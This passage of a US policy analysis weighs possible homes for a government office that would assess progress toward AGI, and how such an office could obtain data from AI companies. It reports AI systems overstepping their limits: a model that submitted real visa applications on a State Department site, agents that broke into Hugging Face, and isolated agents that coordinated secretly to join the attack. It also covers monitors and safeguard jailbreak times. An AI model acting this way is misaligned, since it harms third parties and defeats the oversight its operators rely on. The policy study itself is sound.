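- analyze trends in the test results, including AI's ability to automate its own development;
- propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing continuously;
- recommend standards, licensing rules and any new office or agency that oversight would need;
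- evaluate how likely the tested systems are to approach superintelligence or escape human oversight.

The program would also prepare options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Unless Congress renewed it, the program would end after seven years, which is long enough to check early forecasts against events.

For an AGI assessment, the bill has two large gaps. It requires information about systems the program has tested, but no forecast for any particular date. It also does not require an assessment of China's progress. The department's intelligence units could help fill the second gap, but only if someone told them to. The bill provides no new money for either task.

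### A crowded field of bills

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and had moved no further by June 2026, according to the bill-tracking site LegisLetter (*S. 2938*). In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the end of that month, wider Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

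The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, where, as Lau and colleagues note, Democrats will control both chambers. But it would compete with proposals that favor other agencies. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes proposals that would give powers over AI models to the commerce secretary, NIST or the homeland security secretary. Another bill, introduced in November, would send models to the National Security Agency for review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Energy Department's best chance may be to get responsibility for the nuclear part of a larger law. Maloy and Jacobs joined Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, in releasing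 an outline of broader AI safety legislation on November 19.

### A promoter judging its own program

The strongest historical evidence against housing the assessment in the Energy Department comes from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors under a 1954 law. In 1970 and 1971, scientists in Idaho ran small-scale tests of the emergency cooling that was supposed to keep a reactor core from melting after a pipe broke. Most of the water escaped through the break before it reached the model core. The commission argued that such a small model proved little about a full-size reactor. But at the commission's 1972 public hearings on its cooling rules, some of its own laboratory experts testified that they had doubts.

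Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research, promotion and weapons work to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Housing an AGI assessment in the department could recreate the old conflict. If scientists at a laboratory found that AI had barely sped up their research, they would weaken Gil's case for more money. If they found that a partner's model was dangerous, they might offend a company whose computers the program was using. Google alone has committed $40 million in AI use and cloud credits.

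The department could also gain from exaggerating AI's prospects. A forecast that superintelligence was near would support a request for bigger computers, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the same officials recommend nationalizing the technology. If Congress agreed, it might well put the Energy Department in charge. Some lawmakers have been willing to have the department both develop AI and evaluate its risks. The 2024 bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years to do both, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a summary in a database of AI laws.

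Defenders can argue that the precedent applies only in part, because an assessor would not license anything. They can also correctly note that the laboratories reported the bad news about emergency cooling and headquarters resisted it. But the laboratories depend on headquarters for money. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, lost his job in 1973 and later linked his departure to his concern about reactor safety.

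The weapons program offers a more convincing reply to the concern about conflicts of interest. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories must judge whether the nuclear weapons they look after are still safe and reliable. Congress requires them to have teams of experts challenge their conclusions. The directors then report to the secretaries of energy and defense, who must by law pass the reports to the president unchanged. The directors are judging their own laboratories' work, so the conflict of interest is at least as sharp as it would be over AI. Congress addressed it with these safeguards and left the work with the people who knew the weapons best.

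Congress could use the same law as a model for AI by putting the assessors in a weapons laboratory, funding them separately from Genesis and requiring the energy secretary to forward their findings unaltered. This would not remove every conflict of interest, since the weapons laboratories also use AI companies' products. But Gil would not control the assessors' budget, and an energy secretary who disagreed with a forecast would have to object openly.

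### From physics to machine learning and strategy

The laboratories have a history of bomb design, but their physicists' training is also useful for understanding AI. Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the best-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, was a theoretical physicist, and the paper describes AI with the kind of formula that physicists use for natural systems. In that formula, a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, so ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11 percent.

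The laboratories have also worked on machine learning for decades. In October 2026 they published guidance for researchers who use AI coding tools, including material on AI safety and on evaluating and monitoring AI agents (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026)). This is evidence that their staff can use and check AI systems, but weaker evidence that they can forecast AI, because the laboratories do not train the most capable commercial models and so see less of how developers improve them.

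Forecasting AI also differs from simulating an explosion. Weapons scientists start from well-tested equations, but no such equations connect Kaplan's formula to a model's research ability. Scientists used to reliable equations might trust the parts of AI they can calculate too much, or they might be quicker than others to notice when a trend has no theory behind it. The laboratories could find out which by asking their own staff and outside AI researchers to forecast the same test results, then scoring both groups a year later.

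The laboratories would find it harder to build expertise in strategy. Z Division's original task was to work out what a foreign program could build, which is only one part of a net assessment. Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, which dates from the 1990s, studies deterrence and competition between major powers, so the laboratories have some experience with the subject. But judging whether Chinese factories will adopt AI faster than American ones requires economists and specialists on China, and few of the laboratories' 40,000 researchers are likely to be either.

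A group modeled on Z Division could still do the work that best suits the laboratories. It could estimate the computing power behind a secret Chinese training run, examine a stolen or smuggled chip, and judge whether a company's defenses would stop a foreign service from copying a model. The Iraq estimate suggests that the group's technical findings should reach the president in its own words, and that it should not have to endorse the broader conclusions other analysts draw from them.

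## The case for a new body

Each existing option has a weakness that a bigger budget would not fix. The Office of Net Assessment writes for the secretary of defense, who controls only part of what AGI would affect. The intelligence agencies traditionally do not assess American programs. CAISI has orders to help US companies compete, and the Energy Department would be judging a technology that it promotes. Supporters of a new body want Congress or the president to give it a mandate written specifically for long-range assessment of AGI, rather than adapt offices built for other purposes.

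The one clear advantage of a new body is that its staff would have no other mission to protect. But it would open without secure rooms, agreements with AI companies, analysts or regular readers, and it would have to get much of its evidence from the agencies it was supposed to improve on.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, weighed this advantage against the drawbacks. Its *AI Regulatory Options Memo* (2023) compares a standalone agency, an office in an existing department and a unit in the White House, without choosing among them. A one-page companion, *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, lists the pros and cons. Both papers concern a regulator, so only some of their points apply to an office that assesses AI.

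| Location | Points that carry over to assessment | Points that matter only for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone agency | Builds expertise and memory across sectors, but is slow and costly to set up and may struggle to hire | Takes rule-making away from departments that know each industry |
| Office in an existing department | Costs less and can use the host's resources, but the host's mission may narrow its view | Can use the department's legal authority, but may end up rubber-stamping decisions |
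| White House unit | Gives departments neutral ground on which to work together | Cannot regulate directly |

The White House unit benefits most from the change of purpose, because its main drawback applies only if the office issues rules.

### A White House office

A president can create a White House office by executive order, without Congress. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a university policy program, proposed this route for a US Artificial Intelligence Service that would advise agencies short of technical expertise. It modeled the proposal on the US Digital Service, which President Obama set up in 2014. In January 2025, President Trump needed only an executive order to turn the Digital Service into a home for his cost-cutting program, the Department of Government Efficiency.

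On its first day, an assessment office of this kind could borrow analysts from several departments, ask each department for its existing work on AI and call officials to a meeting. It would answer to the president, probably through the national security adviser or the chief of staff. It would have no legal power to demand anything from an AI company.

Congress can also create a White House office, but this takes longer. It established the post of National Cyber Director in January 2021. The first director took office that summer but didn't get a budget, of $21 million, until November.

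The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, recommends two new bodies. One is a six-month steering committee that would report directly to the president and launch several large government AGI programs. It is modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists helped create radar and the atomic bomb. The other, which is closer to an assessment office, is a small team of technology strategists who would work full time under the vice president. The memo recommends this team because AGI is tied to energy, networks, data centers and computing, and the competition in those sectors will outlast any crash program.

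The memo gives an idea of what such a team could write in its first few weeks. It outlines a net assessment of the United States and China, using only public figures to compare their technology, national ambition and infrastructure. Private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times greater in the United States than in China, while China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022.

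The same memo also shows the risk of placing forecasters so close to strategy. It says the next level of AGI was expected in 2025, citing a blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman and an article by the project's own president, but it names no observation that would confirm the forecast. Its stated subject is how to make sure America wins, which leaves a team little room to question the race itself.

### An independent agency

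Only Congress can create an independent agency. The president would normally appoint its leaders, but they would answer to Congress for their budget and work. In principle, the White House could not dictate their findings.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes a commission modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, with seats divided almost equally between the two parties and a chair chosen by the president. The proposal would move CAISI out of the Commerce Department and into the new commission. The commission would then start with testers and working relationships with companies, which an agency built from nothing would lack at first. ControlAI advises against placing an institute in the Defense Department or the intelligence community, because legal rules on dealing with Americans would make it hard for the institute to work with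 US companies.

A two-party commission suits an agency that decides cases better than one that makes forecasts. A judgment that AI will do most AI research by 2030 would carry little weight if three commissioners from one party had outvoted two from the other. A single director with a long fixed term would avoid such votes but not all political pressure, since a president might still dismiss the director early. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove them only for cause.

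In 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King considered a new agency and then decided against it. They wanted federal oversight of AI that could help someone make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* lists four possible overseers. The first is an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. This body would draw on each department's specialists and keep the departments in touch with one another. The second is the Commerce Department, which has NIST and the bureau that runs export controls. The third is the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and laboratories, and the fourth is a new agency.

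That December the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, according to Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The bill had no real chance of passing because that Congress ended about two weeks later. The senators' choice of an existing department suggests that even sympathetic legislators find a new agency hard to defend. But they were designing a regulator, which benefits from the export-control powers Commerce already holds, and an assessment office has much less use for those powers.

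### A research center outside government

A federally funded research and development center is a private organization, usually run by a nonprofit or a university, that works for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. Sixteen of the Energy Department's laboratories are such centers. Others, including those that the nonprofit research organization RAND runs for the Pentagon, consist mainly of analysts.

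An agency can create a center by contract, or Congress can order one. In 1990 Congress called for a Critical Technologies Institute to study technology policy for the White House science office. RAND ran it until 2003, by which time it had been renamed the Science and Technology Policy Institute. Another nonprofit, the Institute for Defense Analyses, then took over. An AGI center could follow the same pattern, with a sponsor in the White House and a staff outside it.

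This design could put experienced analysts to work sooner than the other three. An existing center already has security clearances, secure offices and people who write long-range studies, so a sponsor could assign it a question about Chinese computing power as soon as funding arrived. A new center would take longer because the sponsor would have to choose an operator, which would then have to hire staff.

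The Special Competitive Studies Project considers a small government staff supported by such a center as one of four ways to staff a new body. It expects this model to provide lasting expertise and reduce conflicts of interest, but doubts that it would save money overall and questions whether the center could attract good people for long. Rotating fellows from companies and universities would have fresher knowledge, but a company might refuse to share its plans with a fellow who could be working for a competitor a year later. Part-time contractors would be cheaper still, but might not get all the work done. A permanent government staff would have the fewest conflicts of interest, but would cost more and mean less movement of talent between government and industry.

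An outside research center depends heavily on its sponsor, which chooses the questions and can keep the answers to itself. An official who did not want to know whether export controls were failing might never assign the question. A government office would also have to take responsibility for the final judgment, since a contractor can advise on policy but cannot speak for the government. The center would therefore work better as a source of analysts for another institution than as the home for all of the assessment work.

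### A small hub

The Federation of American Scientists' proposed coordination hub would leave testing with CAISI and secret collection with the intelligence agencies. A staff of perhaps 20 to 30 people could gather the results, look for contradictions and write the comparison. CAISI might find, for example, that a Chinese model had nearly matched an American one, while intelligence analysts believed its developer had too few chips to train it. Either the chip estimate is wrong, or the developer has found a training method that needs fewer chips or copied someone else's model. No agency has a clear duty to find out which, and the answer would change the forecast.

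In June 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced a bill for an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would assess how the United States compared with its rivals in several critical technologies, including AI. They argued that no federal agency had this job. The president would establish the office, which would bring together experts from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and elsewhere and combine classified information with commercial data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Of the proposals discussed here, it comes closest to net assessment because the office would have compared the United States with other countries. However, the bill did not single out AGI, so the office's director could have spent the whole budget on other technologies, such as semiconductors and batteries.

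Either Congress or the president could create a hub, and the National Counterterrorism Center shows how one can become permanent. President George W. Bush opened a smaller center in May 2003 to combine what the agencies knew about terrorism. He replaced it with the present center in August 2004, and Congress put that center into law in December. Many of its analysts came on loan from other agencies. The four senators' framework also called for specialists on loan from other agencies, alongside AI scientists and engineers, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

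A hub could immediately read what the agencies had already written, if they shared it, but even full access would not guarantee a good assessment. On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria a month earlier, and the government had other information about the plot. The Senate intelligence committee later found that nobody, including the counterterrorism center, had put the pieces together. An AGI hub would face a similar problem with more technical and less urgent evidence, so it would need some people who could recognize an important test result without an agency telling them it mattered.

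### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force is something between a White House office and a hub. He announced it on October 4, 2026, and it adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to produce its report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts them from the adoption of the charter, which would make the report due around February 12, 2027. Counting from the announcement would make it due on February 1.

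All four leaders have other demanding jobs. The chair, Jay Clayton, runs ODNI. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Members include Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth, and the investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

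The White House has released few details of the charter, so most of what is known comes from press reports. The task force's report must cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Officials still expect industry to continue doing most of the risk management, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

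At the October meeting the leaders divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, a Reuters report, describes these assignments:

| Work | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and the response to them | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Carrying out the White House accord with AI companies | Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
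| Study of AI risk | Sacks |
| Effects on work and the economy | Reported to the Labor Department |

The risk study will come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers that Sacks co-chairs. Gold lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". None of these requires the council to estimate when AI might automate research or to compare the United States with China. The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

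The reporting process grew out of an incident that *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately, then put Michael in charge of designing a way for them to do so.

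A day after the October meeting, existing agencies published the technical guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence and notifying the government. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around its operator's limits.

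The Justice Department announced the most recent addition, a separate task force, on November 5. Attorney General Todd Blanche assigned it to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, and it will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It took over the staff and open cases of an earlier AI task force, which shows that the administration is willing to fold one such group into another within a year.

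### Could the task force become the assessment office?

The task force already has the president's attention and regular contact with AI companies, both of which a new body would take years to acquire. Its chair can also call on the intelligence agencies. But it apparently lacks a permanent analytic staff. The White House has announced leaders, members and committees, but no analysts, budget or director of research. Financial Express notes that the task force will not function as an AI research laboratory. The October assignments fit this pattern, since the outside advisers will write the risk study and the agencies wrote the technical guidance.

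Without its own analysts, the task force will have trouble challenging what others tell it. Suppose the science council reports that companies can keep their models under control, while CAISI's unpublished tests suggest otherwise. Clayton could ask both groups to explain their findings, but he would need someone with time and technical knowledge to judge the explanations, and the vice chairs have too much else to do.

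The incident reports could still become valuable evidence for forecasters. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. A long series of reports using one definition of an incident might show whether agents become harder to control as they become more capable. But someone would have to interpret the numbers. If companies reported 10 control incidents in one year and 40 in the next, while the use of agents grew fivefold, the rate of incidents would have fallen by a fifth. Better monitoring could also raise the count even if the models' behavior stayed the same.

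The charter allows the task force to be extended beyond 120 days or its functions to be transferred to an agency, according to Hindustan Times. Either would give Trump a simple way to create an assessment office. He could keep Clayton's group as the audience and add a staff with no coordinating duties to write a yearly comparison of the United States and China. An extension without such a staff would lead to more meetings and perhaps better incident reports, but not an assessment. The February report will be the first good evidence of which option the administration favors. If it includes a dated forecast and the name of whoever will check it, the group has begun to do some of the assessment work.

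Democrats have criticized the arrangement for other reasons. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. Democrats will control both chambers when the report arrives. Congress could then fund a permanent staff, though Democrats may not want that staff to report to Clayton.

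### The British example

Britain turned a task force into a permanent institute. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for the task force to work on the most capable AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and had direct access to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. By Hogarth's account, the science department then employed only one full-time researcher with experience with such models, so recruiting more was an early priority. In November the task force became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

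By 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models, often before their release, and researches how to make them safer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Their success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025 on simplified tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers.

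The institute also measured how safeguards changed over time. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This defense improved alongside the capabilities it is meant to contain, so a long-range assessment that tracked only capabilities would overestimate the danger.

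These reports cover more of the job than CAISI's evaluations of individual models. But they describe what models have done so far and do not compare national power. Britain also has less need for a net assessment of the leading rivals because it is not one of them. An American office copied from the institute would still need China specialists and access to secret estimates of China's computing power.

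The British case does not support an independent agency either, because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff, money and purpose were new, but its legal authority and administration came from the existing department. The same arrangement could work in the United States, in either Commerce or the White House. The British institute started with a large budget and a leader whose main task was to hire researchers, and Clayton's group apparently lacks both.

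### Delay, duplication and a lack of allies

A new body could also be slow to publish. In Britain, about 32 months passed between the announcement of the task force and the first trends report. If Congress funded an American counterpart in mid-2027 and it moved at the same speed, its first comparable report would appear in early 2030. If the office had been created to assess whether AI would automate most AI research within three years, that might already have happened by the time the report came out.

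An independent agency could take longer still. Congress authorized the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and issues no regulations, in 1990, but the board did not begin operating until 1998. Supporters of a new body can reply that an assessment office could start work without running its own tests. A president could create a hub by executive order, borrow ten analysts and have an existing research center work on the hardest technical questions while Congress debated a law. The first paper would rely on other people's evidence, but it could be ready within months.

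Duplication is a fair objection to a new body, since several offices already cover part of the subject. The Pentagon has its Super Intelligence Office and is supposed to have the AI Futures Steering Committee, the National Security Agency has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and the Justice Department has its task force. An AI company might reasonably object to a sixth or seventh office asking about its next training run. The America First Policy Institute's proposal would avoid this problem by putting a frontier analysis unit inside CAISI, which already talks to the companies.

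Still, some duplication is useful. The Energy Department's separate judgment about Iraq's aluminum tubes was right when the CIA's was wrong, and with only one analysis the government would have had no record of the doubt. A second opinion on the same evidence also costs little compared with a second set of tests, informants or computers. A new body could therefore be allowed to read and question other agencies' work, but not to build rival versions of their programs. Companies would answer CAISI's questions once, and the new staff would go through CAISI to request anything missing.

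That arrangement makes the new body dependent on agencies that have little reason to help it. ONA had a powerful reader but little other support, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Commerce Department might resent analysts who questioned its export controls, and an intelligence agency might refuse to share the source of its best estimate. A legal right to the agencies' documents would help, but officials can delay complying.

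The new office would do better if it produced something other agencies wanted. Export officials, power supply planners and the Pentagon's budget staff all need an estimate of how much computing power American and Chinese developers will have in three years. If their agencies helped choose the method and could use the figures in their own budget requests, they would have some reason to supply data and to object if a president proposed closing the office. Those budget requests would also give them a stake in the figures, so the director would need the final say over them.

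## Which home could obtain data from the AI companies

Companies hold much of the evidence needed to judge whether AI could soon do most AI research, so every candidate home would be limited by what it could obtain from them. A new office that sent its questions to companies through CAISI would learn no more than CAISI could obtain. Federal testers regularly see unreleased models, but officials have little information about computing plans and automated research beyond what companies choose to publish.

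### What officials can see today

The easiest source is a system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. Anyone can read one, but the developer decides which tests to include and usually publishes the card only when it releases the model to customers. Government tests before release give officials information earlier.

Models in internal use are harder to follow. A company may use a model for its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. These models are the most likely to be automating AI research, so a forecaster who sees only commercial products relies on outdated evidence. Internal models can also cause harm before outsiders know they exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI mainly blamed a highly capable research model that it used only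 internally, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*.

| Evidence | Who in government can see it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Anyone, through system cards | Developers choose the tests |
| Tests before release | CAISI, evaluators from other agencies, and the National Security Agency | Companies take part by choice |
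| Models in internal use | CAISI, for some models; California's emergency office, through risk summaries | No federal duty to report that such a model exists |
| Computing plans | Utilities and permit offices, in fragments | No regular federal report |
| Share of research automated | Anyone, through companies' own figures | No access to the tasks and ratings behind the figures |
| Security of model files | Defense and intelligence agencies, where companies cooperate | No complete picture across companies |

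### Voluntary access through CAISI and the NSA

CAISI has the broadest access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024, and in May 2026 it renegotiated both and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can find out what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Some tests can take place in classified settings. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

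Companies can probably withdraw from their testing agreements when they like. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the Anthropic and OpenAI deals as "updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions without binding them. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for withdrawing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major US developer now takes part, but Meta is not among the five participating companies.

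The scope of the agreements limits a forecaster more than the option to leave them does. One of their purposes is to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, so CAISI's staff have grounds to ask about next year's computing power or the share of research that AI does. But the published terms cover tests of models, and a company could decline to discuss anything else.

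The June 2026 order on early access to models opened another voluntary route, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA's director use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials must respect confidentiality and intellectual property and may not turn the arrangement into a licensing requirement.

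This gives the intelligence community a claim to company data that it lacked a year ago, but the data suit cybersecurity better than forecasting. Developers may ask about models still under development, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a company that kept a model for its own researchers would have no release date. A model that excelled at designing experiments but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers may decline to take part, and that those that take part may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

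Outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. In August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

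### Contracts as a source of data

A customer can make information a condition of purchase. In spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The Pentagon's contracts could require suppliers to describe their tests, report incidents and admit security inspectors. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains that Congress has already ordered the Defense Department to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts and put them into its procurement contracts. A Pentagon office might therefore learn more than CAISI about how suppliers protect their model files.

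Contracts are less useful for forecasting. A buyer of today's model has good reason to ask whether it is secure, but much less reason to ask how many chips the supplier expects to have in 2029. Contracts also cover only companies that sell to the department. The seven did not include Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and the company sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI that spring. An assessment office that depended on defense contracts would have lost contact with a leading developer over a dispute unrelated to forecasting.

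### The Defense Production Act

The federal government briefly required AI companies to report their plans. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defense. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report current and planned training, safety test results and the measures protecting their model files. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finished it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes.

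Revoking the order did not repeal the law behind it. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas for the act's purposes. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, has long used it to survey military suppliers. Marsh suggests using Section 705 to count the AI chips in the United States in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures. Intelligence agencies would look for chips in other countries, which is feasible because data centers are large and give off a lot of heat.

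Section 705 would work better for collecting data on computing plans than on research automation. Chips are an industrial resource that the military needs, so officials could easily defend a survey of them. A company might argue in court that the share of its research done by AI is too remote from national defense. Officials cannot disclose answers that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense. Section 705 is one of the act's temporary provisions, so an office that relied on it for yearly figures would lose them if Congress let it lapse.

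Other federal bodies can compel companies to answer questions. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to describe their business without suspecting them of an offense, and in January 2024 it asked five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their investments and partnerships. Marsh also proposes a joint congressional committee on AGI with subpoena power and its own expert staff. The committee could question a chief executive under oath, but Marsh suggests it might last only two years, which is too short to check most of the forecasts it heard. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a longer-lasting duty to hand over information.

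### State reporting laws

States have moved faster than Congress. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. Developers of frontier models must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

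The summaries of internal use are unusual because they cover models that a company may never release. A developer that had handed most of its research to an AI system might have to discuss what would happen if the system got out of control. But it would not have to report what share of the research the system did, and its own staff would write the summary.

California may pass incident reports to the federal government, so any of the candidate homes could in principle receive them. CAISI would find them easiest to interpret, since it may already have tested the model involved. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also legislated, so a federal office may eventually have three sets of state reports to reconcile. Federal access to these reports would end if Congress overrode state laws on AI development, as the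 House discussion draft proposes.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, are not among CAISI's five partners. Microsoft is a CAISI partner but did not sign.

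Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure the problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

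The audit findings might not reach an assessment office. If an auditor discovered that a company's newest model evades its monitors more often than the previous one, that would be excellent evidence for a forecast. But the auditor would report the finding to the board committee, and the accord's published outline names no government office that must also receive it. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' compliance. Jay Clayton, who shares responsibility for carrying out the accord, could ask the signatories to send audit summaries to an assessment office, but they could refuse.

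Outside evaluators could learn much more by working inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company in September to hosting such "embedded" evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who spent six months with a research team could see which jobs people had stopped doing, how often they corrected the AI's work, and whether projects finished sooner, almost none of which a short test before release would reveal.

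The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what access to internal records can reveal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A score on a hacking test would not have provided this evidence about how AI systems cooperate.

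AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes. An evaluator who depends on a company for income might also hesitate to publish a damaging result. Because federally funded research centers do not get their money from AI companies, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that they assess the testing standards of the NSA, whose director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. An assessment office could likewise pay such a center to place people inside AI companies. These evaluators would still need the companies' permission to enter, but the companies could not threaten their pay.

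### What intelligence agencies may collect at home

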